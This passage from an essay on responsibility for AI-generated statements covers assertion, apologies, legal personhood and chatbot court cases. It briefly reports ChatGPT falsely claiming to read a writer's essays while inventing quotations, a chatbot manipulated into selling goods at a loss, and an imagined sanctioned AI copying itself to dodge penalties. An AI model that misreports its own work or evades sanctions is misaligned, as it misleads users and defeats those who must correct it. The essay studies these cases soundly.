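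In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), Loi and Spielkamp call this sort of failure "imperfect delegation". It includes cases where many people share responsibility, and two kinds of case where people accept a computer's output. In induced acceptance, something pushes them to accept it. For example, a caseworker might have to justify every departure from the system's advice, but never agreement with it. In acceptance through ignorance, people accept the output without knowing enough to judge it. The employee with 30 seconds and no copy of the health advice is in both situations. With the chatbot, nobody at the company accepts the sentence itself. They accepted the system months earlier, and whatever they failed to understand about it at the time affects every answer it gives.

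Loi and Spielkamp's remedy is transparency, either to the public or to auditors, which would help a regulator more than the customer with the baby. *Find the Gap* points out that the people inside such arrangements are rarely in positions where those harmed could hold them to account. A customer who complains about the chatbot will probably reach a call centre, and the directors who approved the chatbot may never hear about the complaint.

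### AI that speaks as a particular person

A manager might train an AI on ten years of her emails and let it answer colleagues in her name. Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, argues that such stand-ins create a new "proxy gap". She focuses mainly on digital and robotic avatars that look and sound like a real person, who sometimes operates them.

Constantinescu's explanation is a paradox about control. A lecturer who speaks through a translating avatar can reach a Japanese audience, and so has more control over the outcome, but no longer chooses the words and may not understand them. Constantinescu adds this loss of control to a problem the philosopher Paula Sweeney had already described, that nobody can be sure an avatar will decide as the real person would in a new situation. Since the person's control and knowledge are both weakened, the usual grounds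 for blaming them are weak too.

Others may still blame someone for what their avatar said, because the words came in that person's voice. After a plane crashes on autopilot, investigators look into what happened before anyone decides that the pilot was at fault. Constantinescu expects that people with avatars will seldom get the same treatment, and they may also blame themselves before looking into what happened. In an experiment she cites, participants felt guilty and wanted to apologise after a robot insulted someone in their voice, without any input from them.

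She proposes four conditions for blaming the person an avatar represents. The person must understand that the AI will shape what the avatar says and does. The AI's training must reflect their own data and values, and they must have had a choice of system. They must be able to veto what the avatar does. Finally, the avatar must really give them more control over outcomes, and it does not if it malfunctions or if its maker concealed the risks. If these conditions are not met, the organisation behind the avatar may be to blame, or nobody may be.

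The veto condition is convincing, and it separates the two ways the manager could use her AI. If she reads each reply before it goes out, she can stop it, so she is responsible for what she lets through. If the replies go out unread, she can be blamed only for switching the system on and for how she set it up.

The condition about training is harder to defend. If a lecturer lets an ordinary chatbot answer students in his name, he is surely more to blame for its mistakes than if he had taken the trouble to personalize it through training.

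Even an avatar that works perfectly can mislead. Constantinescu recalls the 1987 White House summit, where Reagan said that he and Gorbachev were meeting as adversaries. The closest Russian word had overtones of disgust, so the interpreter said "competitors". An AI that chose the literal word would have made no technical error, and Reagan could not have noticed the overtones. It is hard to see how he could have been blamed, unless somebody had warned him not to rely on the AI.

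### The person nearest the failure

So far the worry has been that too few people are to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that someone who had little control gets blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers' reputation.

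One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators relied on a misleading control panel that other people had designed. It showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission called their actions the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, although it also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

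The employee who checks AI drafts could easily end up in the same position, especially since people who review a machine's output often miss its errors. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* warns that the law, too, may hold the nearest human operator liable when that is the wrong party. This may even suit a company, which can point to the reviewer's name on the record and leave its own procedures unchanged.

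The objection is a strong argument against naming a culprit for every bad message, but it does not excuse every reviewer. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Löhr notes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the human driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had managed the risks badly. The driver deserved some of the blame, but was also a convenient person to blame for the rest.

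In the email case, it is fair to judge the employee by what they could have found out in the time available. An employee who had the correct advice on screen and ten minutes to spare cannot claim to be a crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. Nobody reviews the chatbot's answers before they are sent, so the nearest human may be the customer. A company that says its customers should have known better than to trust its chatbot is making them the crumple zone.

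### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that machines create a responsibility gap. "Responsibility" covers several practices, including asking for reasons and demanding that someone put things right, and he thinks we can still use some of them after a machine causes harm. On this view, if nobody was careless, the harm may simply have been an accident, as with Matthias's executive and the lift.

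Löhr replies that speech is different. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday, you are responsible to that friend for its being true, and the friend can demand an apology if it isn't. It is hard to see how something could be a statement if it commits nobody to its truth. So if a chatbot makes statements and nobody is committed to their truth, a commitment is missing that the lift case never involved.

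His main example is an imagined home assistant that adapts to its owner over a year or so. If it says the sun is shining when it isn't, he thinks it would be wrong to hold Amazon responsible, because Amazon sold a device that had to learn and warned that it would make mistakes. Amazon would have to answer for racist remarks, or for errors that continued after the device should have learned better. He may be right about a household device, but the water company has no such excuse. Its customer never agreed to help train anything, and the company put the chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its water. Tigard's reply therefore succeeds on the question of blame, but Löhr is right that calling the chatbot's answer an accident doesn't settle what the company owes.

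Peter Königs raises two other doubts in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022). He thinks believers in the gap have not made clear when it occurs or shown why it should trouble anyone if it does. The email supports his first doubt, since the employee had ordinary control over it. His second is harder to accept in general. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) reviews why people want to fill such gaps, including the difficulty of getting compensation, an apology or an explanation. These losses are serious, but they support only the weak form of the human accountability principle.

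Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think researchers often talk past each other because they leave their assumptions unstated, and that the dispute repeats older ones in the theory of responsibility. Someone who thinks control and knowledge determine whether a person is responsible, before anybody reacts, will find gaps in responsibility wherever those conditions fail. But if responsibility grows out of how people hold one another to account, as others think, those practices can be expected to adapt to new machines.

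*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is useful in the chatbot case because the two problems have different remedies. Keeping a record of the chatbot's answers would help the company find out what went wrong, but it would not have prevented the answer about the baby's bottle.

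### Taking responsibility without being at fault

In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener accepts, for the sake of argument, that some responsibility gaps are real, and asks whether people can close them by choice. He argues that, just as people can make an act permissible by consenting to it, they can make themselves answerable for what an AI did by declaring that they take responsibility, even after the harm has happened. He rejects an earlier proposal under which a military commander would accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. The person who takes responsibility in Kiener's account takes on a duty to answer to those who were harmed, which is less than taking on guilt.

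This reply suits the unread chatbot answer best, because it does not require anyone to have controlled the sentence. The company can announce before launch that it will stand by what the chatbot tells customers. After a mistake, it can write to the customer to explain what went wrong and what it has changed. According to an opinion article in Undark (2026), ethics is partly about "owning what remains afterwards", and the company can do that even if it was not at fault.

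The company has a further reason to volunteer to take responsibility. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. If nobody does, the customer has no good reason to rely on the chatbot, and the company has little reason to offer it.

An employee who signs and sends the reviewed email has already done much of what Kiener describes, but may have had no real choice. Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding individuals responsible for claims they never asserted, and a rule that staff must "take responsibility" for every AI draft could do that. A declaration that a worker makes to keep a job is a poor example of a voluntary act. It would be fairer for the company to make the declaration, since it chose the system and can afford to put things right.

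The weakness of Kiener's solution is that nobody has to volunteer. A firm that expects lawsuits may stay silent, leaving the customers who most need an answer without one. This is a reason to impose some duties by law instead of waiting for someone to accept them.

### Gaps that people might want

Most of these replies treat a responsibility gap as something to close or explain away. In *Tragic choices and the virtue of techno-responsibility gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs someone, and whoever decides has to live with it. People can pretend that the choice was not tragic, pass it to another person, or make it and bear the burden. Passing it to a machine is less of a burden than passing it to a person, but only if everyone accepts that nobody will be to blame for the result.

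Decisions about other people's words provide plausible examples. Suppose a platform has footage of a massacre. If it removes the footage, the public loses evidence of a crime, but if it leaves the footage up, the victims' families will keep coming across it. A moderator who makes such choices all day may suffer for it and still choose no better than a well-designed system would. That is some reason to let the system decide and spare the moderator the guilt. But somebody still has to choose the rule the system applies, and the families still need a person they can appeal to.

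Neither the email nor the chatbot's answer involved a tragic choice, because there was no moral reason to tell a parent that filtered water was safe. A different argument for tolerating gaps fits the chatbot better. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same with AI if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each individual as low as possible, and fails as rarely as the technology allows.

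Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that this assumes we already know what counts as reasonable care, which is the hardest part to decide. Engineers have had centuries to work that out for bridges, but a company that lets a chatbot advise parents about contaminated water has far less experience to go on. If the company sets its own standard of care, it also decides when it can be blamed.

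## Whether an AI can answer for its own words

The parent who asked the water company's chatbot about a baby's bottle got a false sentence that nobody at the company had written or read. If no human deserves blame for it, perhaps the chatbot should answer for it. That would make sense only if the chatbot had made a statement, which takes more than producing a sentence.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentence has its ordinary English meaning, and can be true or false, even if the chatbot has no mind and means nothing by it. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied "I am actually reading them" and quoted lines she had never written. Guinzburg could tell that the quotations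 were false without deciding whether ChatGPT had lied to her.

### What a speaker takes on

Philosophers call assertion a speech act, which is something a person does by using words, like promising or asking. Saying a sentence is not enough to assert it. As Williams and Bayne point out in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has not asserted anything.

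*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes several accounts of what else assertion requires. On one account, to assert is to speak subject to a certain rule. Philosophers disagree about the rule, which might be to say only what is true, what one has good grounds for, or what one knows. On another account, to assert something is to commit oneself to it. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, explains this commitment as giving hearers permission to rely on what the speaker says. They can call her to account if she did not believe it or does not act in line with it.

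Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots can assert things. Developers train chatbots to be informative, so informing people is arguably their function. Chatbots switch between stating facts, asking questions and writing fiction, and users worry much less about false sentences in the fiction. Chatbots can also defend or explain a claim, and withdraw it when a user shows that it is wrong.

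Language models also seem to have some grasp of the rules of assertion. An experiment in *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested which sentences they thought a character called Robin could say in 12 situations. Almost all the models allowed Robin to assert that a skywalk was not safe if she believed it, even when her evidence suggested otherwise. This fits a rule that people may assert only what they believe. But a model can apply this rule to Robin without being bound by it, as a chess referee can apply the rules without playing.

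### Intentions, ownership and something to lose

One long-standing objection is that speaking is an action, and acting requires intentions of one's own. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that printed sentences matching its internal state. If it printed the wrong sentence, he argued, it would have broken down, whereas a person who says something false may be lying. He thought assertion depends on being able to decide whether to say what one believes.

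By this test, the answer about the baby's bottle looks like a breakdown. Engineers would check the chatbot's data and instructions, and would probably not suspect it of wanting to mislead a parent. But researchers now study whether AI models deceive people, so the test may give different results for different systems. There is also some evidence that models have states resembling beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite research on two LLaMA models that found patterns of internal activity tracking whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

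In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can treat its actions as its own and answer for them. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, it can answer the same question in different ways, but Keshet argues that this is not choice because the model endorses none of the answers. Keshet takes the same view of "reasoning" models that generate several answers and select one, because they typically select by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

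Describing the mechanism cannot settle the matter on its own, because one could also describe a human brain without mentioning endorsement. Keshet accepts that genuine understanding might have a physical basis, so the argument needs independent evidence that models lack such understanding. The argument is more convincing about commitment. If a customer asks the chatbot the same question in two separate conversations and gets "boil the water" in one and "filtering is enough" in the other, neither answer affects the other. A person who had said both would owe the customer a retraction.

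Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with human designers, deployers, users and institutions. But the difficulty with responsibility gaps is that even if the model is not responsible, it does not follow that any of them is.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making an assertion. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, while one trained further for accuracy may meet it, but even that model fails the second.

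A sanction can be as mild as a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, hearers must keep track of how reliable the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A chatbot may meet the first two conditions, because people can track its reliability and developers use people's ratings to train it. But it probably has no interests that a bad reputation could harm. Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody has punished it. Making models more accurate does not answer this objection, because accuracy would not give them interests that could be harmed.

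### Quasi-assertion and proto-assertion

Some philosophers reply that even if assertion in the full sense requires a mind, chatbots make "quasi-assertions", which serve much the same purpose. In one of their examples, passengers hear about a gate change over an airport loudspeaker, and they learn about it in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) denies that today's language models communicate knowledge in the same way people do. In the standard case, a speaker passes on knowledge by considering the hearer's aims and trying to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this a form of respect and argues that anyone shown such respect within a shared undertaking must return it. Since people owe no such respect to today's language models, the models cannot be showing it to people.

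But a bored employee who doesn't care about the passengers can still assert something by announcing a gate. Almotahari treats uncooperative speech as possible only against a background of ordinary cooperation, and the computer's announcement may depend on the same background. Either way, if the gate is wrong, passengers will complain to the airport or airline that made the announcement.

Williams and Bayne propose a category between asserting and not asserting, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting, although she may only partly understand the word and has little sense of her own credibility. Williams and Bayne think chatbots do something similar, though with a different mix of abilities. This seems a fair description of chatbots, but it is no reason to hold them responsible. Someone who drives to the wrong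 place because of what a toddler said cannot reasonably demand that the toddler make amends.

### Making a statement through someone else's words

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Nickel divides the speaker's role in two. The machine supplies the words, while responsibility for them lies with a person or company, or with nobody. He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole-wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and does the talking, but anyone who wants to know why they bought flour should ask Bart. This is proxy assertion, in which one party, the principal, makes a statement through another.

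Nickel also saw how a company might abuse the arrangement. If its ticketing system overlooked a price rise, the company might claim the sales were not binding because they did not reflect its intentions. Air Canada's later argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity served a similar purpose. Nickel thought legal and institutional rules would have to help determine whom a computer speaks for.

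Spokespeople show what it takes for a principal to adopt someone else's words. In 2017 Barack Obama denied through his spokesman, Kevin Lewis, that he had ordered surveillance of any American citizen. On Ludwig's account, for the denial to be Obama's, he had to authorise Lewis to speak for him, and the audience had to understand how spokespeople work and know that Lewis was his. Lewis was repeating a prepared statement. Other spokespeople answer questions in their own words, and Butlin and Viebahn think these spokespeople make their own assertions about what the principal believes. Such spokespeople can lose credibility if they get it wrong.

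A ghostwriter's readers do not need to know that the ghostwriter exists. But commissioning words is not enough to adopt them. A speech that a politician orders becomes her statement only when she delivers it. Similarly, the water company's employee adopted the AI's words on the company's behalf by reading the email and sending it.

A railway adopts the words of a recorded announcement before passengers hear them. It approves "mind the gap" and decides when the equipment should play it, so the warning is the railway's even when nobody is on duty. Adopting words in advance requires the railway to know them and to control the circumstances in which passengers will hear them.

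### What a company adopts when nobody reads the answer

The chatbot's answer about the baby's bottle fits none of these cases exactly. Nobody read or approved the words before they went out, and the chatbot cannot answer for its own mistakes as a human spokesperson can. But the company adopted the arrangement by putting the chatbot on its website and inviting customers to ask about their water.

Williams and Bayne's first objection to treating chatbots as proxies is that many chatbots have no clear principal. If a police department uses an AI to issue traffic fines, the department has endorsed its outputs in general. But when a student asks a general-purpose chatbot about history, it is much less clear whose statement the answer is. This objection limits the proxy idea but doesn't refute it. It may even be useful to know that some AI output is nobody's statement, because readers can then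 treat it with more caution.

Their other objection, taken from Butlin and Viebahn, is that a proxy is either a mere conduit or free to interpret its principal. A chatbot seems to do more than a conduit, but a free interpreter needs the mental capacities in dispute. This is a serious problem for explaining what the chatbot itself is doing, but it matters less to what the company owes, because a company can permit people to rely on words no matter what produced them.

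A company can state something it never considered, even if the statement contradicts its own printed advice. Similarly, a railway that misprints a timetable has told passengers the wrong time, even if nobody at the railway ever believed the train left then, because it published the timetable for passengers to use.

A company's responsibility for what its chatbot says has limits. If a customer coaxes a water company's chatbot into recommending shares, she can hardly take this as the company's financial advice. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes weakens the company's invitation to rely on it, but cannot cancel that invitation while the same page encourages parents to ask the chatbot whether their water is safe.

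Whether anyone read an AI-drafted letter before it was sent affects blame more than it affects whether the sender is committed to what it says. A manager who signs the letter without reading it commits the company as fully as one who read it closely, because the recipient cannot tell the difference. The company should therefore find it hard to disown the letter.

Löhr thinks proxies cannot close the gap, because the commitments people make in speech hold between the particular parties to a conversation. In his view, either chatbots do not really speak, or people need to broaden the notion of responsibility to cover them. This problem is more troubling for his imagined home assistant than for a company's chatbot, because the parent went to the water company's website to get an answer from the company.

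Adopting a statement does not give it good grounds. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that an AI should give a definite answer to a high-stakes question only if it can show grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined". If a citizen asked whether a cabinet secretary had engaged in serious corruption, the grounds would include the standard for "serious", such as a threshold of $500,000, so that the citizen could dispute the threshold as well as the evidence. Jülich leaves the institutions that set the threshold to defend it. Similarly, the water company could link each answer to official health advice to help customers check it, but the company would still have to answer for any mistake.

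### The apology as a test case

Apologising requires more of a speaker than asserting does. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a case in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot, at the start of a conversation, that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot had no record of that answer, but it replied with an apology that included an expression of regret, an assurance that the user's trust was important to it, and a question about what the topic had been.

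Magnus and colleagues measure such replies against the philosopher Nick Smith's list of 12 features of the weightiest apologies. For example, the person apologising acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility for the wrong, has the standing to accept blame, feels appropriate emotions, and commits to making amends and not repeating the offence. A bank's recorded apology to callers on hold is at the other extreme and has hardly any of these features. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots' apologies are longer than the recording but no better.

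They give two reasons why a chatbot might be able to assert things but not apologise. An apology changes the relationship between two parties, so the speaker needs a certain social standing as well as beliefs. It also requires beliefs about oneself, and a chatbot can produce the word "I" without having any, merely because the word is common in its training text.

Pretending that a chatbot means what it says does not make it answerable for its words either. Mallory argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) that people who use a chatbot are in effect pretending that its outputs mean something, and can learn about the world by doing so. Magnus and colleagues compare this to finding a patch of sky by looking for Orion's belt, which works even though no hunter is there. But pretending that a chatbot has apologised reveals nothing about the world beyond the chatbot. The pretence may still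 benefit the company. Magnus and colleagues cite research suggesting that users prefer chatbot apologies that contain explanations and empathy, so a company could use such apologies to win back a customer's trust without fixing anything.

Requiring emotion would also exclude companies, which feel no more guilt than chatbots do. But a company can investigate what happened, admit fault, pay compensation and change how it works. The water company can let an AI draft its apology to the parent, as long as someone with the authority to commit the company knows the facts and approves the letter. An automatic "I'm sorry" from the chatbot, before anyone at the company has heard of the complaint, is closer to the bank's recording.

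The July 2025 apology in Grok's name used the word "we" and described changes to the code, which suggests that xAI was apologising through the chatbot's account. But a reader could also take it for Grok's own apology, which would have committed nobody to anything. An apology in xAI's own name would have made clear who was apologising.

### Making an AI a legal person

In a 2025 lecture, Schlangen linked assertion to personhood. If only persons can assert things, then either language models are persons or they do not assert anything. The law can be applied before this is settled, since it already treats companies as persons for practical purposes.

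In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. In October 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, have since made a stronger case. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so people could, for example, sue an AI that has no right to vote. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. Under maritime law, when a distant shipowner ignores a claim, the claimant can sue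 the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an AI's funds or halt its software.

Leibo and colleagues accept the objection that an AI without property has nothing to lose by being punished, and suggest requiring some AIs to hold registered capital or insurance. They base this on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave for doing business. They also warn that an AI under sanction could copy itself and return with new credentials, so each one would need an identity it could not discard.

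The money could compensate victims whether or not the AI minded losing it. It is less clear that losing money would deter the AI. Fines might change the behaviour of an agent built to protect its balance, but on Butlin and Viebahn's view this might be no more of a punishment than recalibrating the thermometer. The parent could also be paid from the fund and still not know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

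The *peculium* also shows how personhood could shield an AI's makers and owners, because it capped the slave owner's liability at the value of the fund. Suppose the water company registered its chatbot as a legal person with £50,000 of capital, and the chatbot's answers caused £400,000 of harm. The victims would recover an eighth of their losses, and the company that chose the chatbot and profited from it would pay nothing more. This is close to Leo XIV's worry that legal personhood could hide the people behind an AI. Compulsory insurance could cover the whole loss, but a legislature can require the company to insure its chatbot without making the chatbot a person.

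Leibo and colleagues argue that a simpler rule, requiring every AI to have a responsible human or corporate owner, would be insufficient. Owners can die, hide behind shell companies, or argue that they could not have foreseen what their AI would do. Lawmakers can deal with the last problem by making owners liable whether or not they foresaw the harm. The other two are harder, but an owner hiding from the courts is unlikely to register an AI and deposit capital for it. Personhood would help most when an honest owner had registered the AI and deposited the capital before dying, a very different situation from a company running a chatbot on its website.

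Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that a court can hear a case against a ship without treating the ship as a person. When the United States brought a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828, nobody held the wine responsible. The procedure let the court decide who should have the casks, even if the owner was absent or unknown. By the same reasoning, a court could seize an ownerless AI's funds without recognising the AI as a person.

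They also distinguish two kinds of legal personhood. The law makes a company a person in order to organise relations between people. A human being has what they call legal identity, where the law recognises a person who already exists. They think the law may become incoherent if it treats every future AI as an object, for instance when people want to marry their companion robots or leave them money. But they would consider personhood only for AIs that are advanced enough and distinct enough from one another. The water company's chatbot would be hard to pick out as an individual, because the same model may be holding thousands of conversations at once, for several companies. It is unclear whether the legal person would be the model, the water company's version of it, or the conversation with the parent.

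For now, AI systems are legally objects rather than persons everywhere that the law has addressed the question, according to Alexander and colleagues. Some American states have made this explicit. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of "person" in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. These provisions prevent a company from naming its chatbot as the legal person at fault, but they do not settle whether the company, the provider or the customer should bear the loss.

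## When a company's chatbot misleads a customer

Commercial law had to settle who answers for automatic messages long before companies had chatbots, because computers were already exchanging orders and invoices by the 1990s. Under the United Nations Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) drafted in 1996, a message counts as the sender's own if it came from a system that the sender programmed, or had someone else program, to operate automatically. The recipient may assume that the sender meant to send what arrived, unless reasonable care would have revealed an error in transmission. A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, but more than 100 jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024).

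The 1996 rule suits a program that reorders stock when the shelves run low better than it suits a chatbot, because most companies that use a chatbot did not program it. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, therefore assigns an automated system's output to whoever uses the system to produce it, unless the parties to a contract have agreed on another procedure. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular message and cannot disown it merely because it was unexpected.

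UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind the output, and other laws determine what that person owes. By default, a business bears the risk of what its system produces, but an optional article makes an exception. For example, a shop's chatbot might sell a €900 fridge for €9. The customer cannot hold the shop to that price if the shop could not reasonably have expected the offer and the customer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. At €450, the customer might well think the fridge was discounted, and the exception would not help the shop.

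The exception could also cover customers who manipulate a chatbot. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop and people persuaded it to sell goods at a loss. A buyer who had set out to persuade it could hardly claim to have thought the shop expected such a sale.

The 2024 law applies only to forming and carrying out contracts. It would matter if the water company's chatbot quoted a customer the wrong price, but it would be little help to the parent who got bad advice about a baby's bottle, who would need the ordinary law on misleading statements.

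### The bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what such a customer has to prove. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline did not pay.

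Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and later accounts often attribute those words to the airline itself. The airline's actual argument went further, since it would also have freed the company from answering for its human staff. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. The airline was responsible for everything on that site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

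Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Besides the usual elements of negligence, the customer must show that the company's statement was untrue or misleading and that it was reasonable to rely on it. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling him a service. His reliance was reasonable because nothing indicated that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another, and customers do not have to check a company's web pages against each other. By the same reasoning, the water company could not defend itself by pointing to correct advice elsewhere on its site.

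Moffatt had claimed $880 but received $650.88 in damages, because taxes and charges would have applied to the cheaper tickets too. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

The finding of carelessness is the least developed part of the decision. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers's reasons for finding that it took too little care mostly explain why a customer would have trusted the answer. A company with records of thorough testing might therefore do better under the same legal standard. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers but did not supply the relevant text, so the tribunal never considered whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. The ruling is also a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts.

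The decision also leaves open whether anyone wrote the false answer in advance. If an employee did, the case was much like one about a misprinted brochure.

### Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick

A German court has since decided a case in which nobody had scripted the chatbot's answers (DLA Piper, 2026). In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments, whether the two doctors who run it were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered that they were and offered an appointment. In response to further questions, it also called them a "specialist in aesthetic medicine" and a "specialist in aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed the training and examination that a German specialist title requires.

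A consumer association sent Aesthetify a formal warning. The company switched the chatbot off, then instructed it to respond neutrally to questions about specialists and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". It admitted the answers were false but would not sign a promise to pay a penalty if they recurred. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour.

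Aesthetify's main defence was that the chatbot's answers were not the company's conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and no human had decided on any of them. The court accepted that nobody had decided on the individual answers, but considered it enough that the company had decided to put the chatbot on its website, set up in this way. It relied on a 2021 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from users' answers without human involvement. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* summarises the result as treating a chatbot's responses as the conduct of the business that uses it. The company's quick repair also counted against it, because stopping the error with an instruction and a filter showed that it had some control over the chatbot.

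Aesthetify also argued that the court should treat the chatbot like a third party. Under German competition law, the operator of an online marketplace only has to take possible and reasonable precautions against what its sellers do. Aesthetify said it could not have foreseen the false titles and so had no duty to prevent them. The court replied that a chatbot is a technical means of communication, not a third party, so Aesthetify was responsible for its own breach. It added that the company would have lost even under the more lenient rule, because people considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company could easily have dealt with that question before launch.

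Accurate source material did not excuse Aesthetify either. It said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions, which contained no false claims about the two men. The court thought a careful business should have realised that the chatbot might still invent an answer, and it held the company responsible for its contractor's failure to guard against this. This matters to any company that connects a language model to its own documents, because accurate documents make false answers less likely but cannot rule them out.

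Finally, Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check their answers. The court found no evidence for this, and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they believe machines make fewer mistakes. It also doubted that Aesthetify would have installed the chatbot if the company had expected customers to distrust it.

The court ordered the company to stop making the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning. The association did not have to show that any patient had relied on the answers, or that Aesthetify had been careless. In that respect, the Hamm ruling reaches further than *Moffatt*. But unlike the remedy in *Moffatt*, the order does not compensate anyone who was misled. A patient who has already chosen a doctor because of a false title would have to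 bring a separate claim.

The court did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions, because the questions in this case were neutral. Its ruling was not yet final in June 2026, when Aesthetify had permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). *Trust is not enough* (Pemsel, 2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice recently tightened retailers' liability when they outsource advertising to Google and it places unlawful advertisements on other companies' platforms. This suggests that the court may reject a company's argument that it had lost control over what its chatbot said, although advertisements and chatbot answers could raise different questions.

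### Statutes that bar the excuse

Some American states have passed laws on this question before their courts ruled on it. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it autonomously caused the harm they are being sued over.

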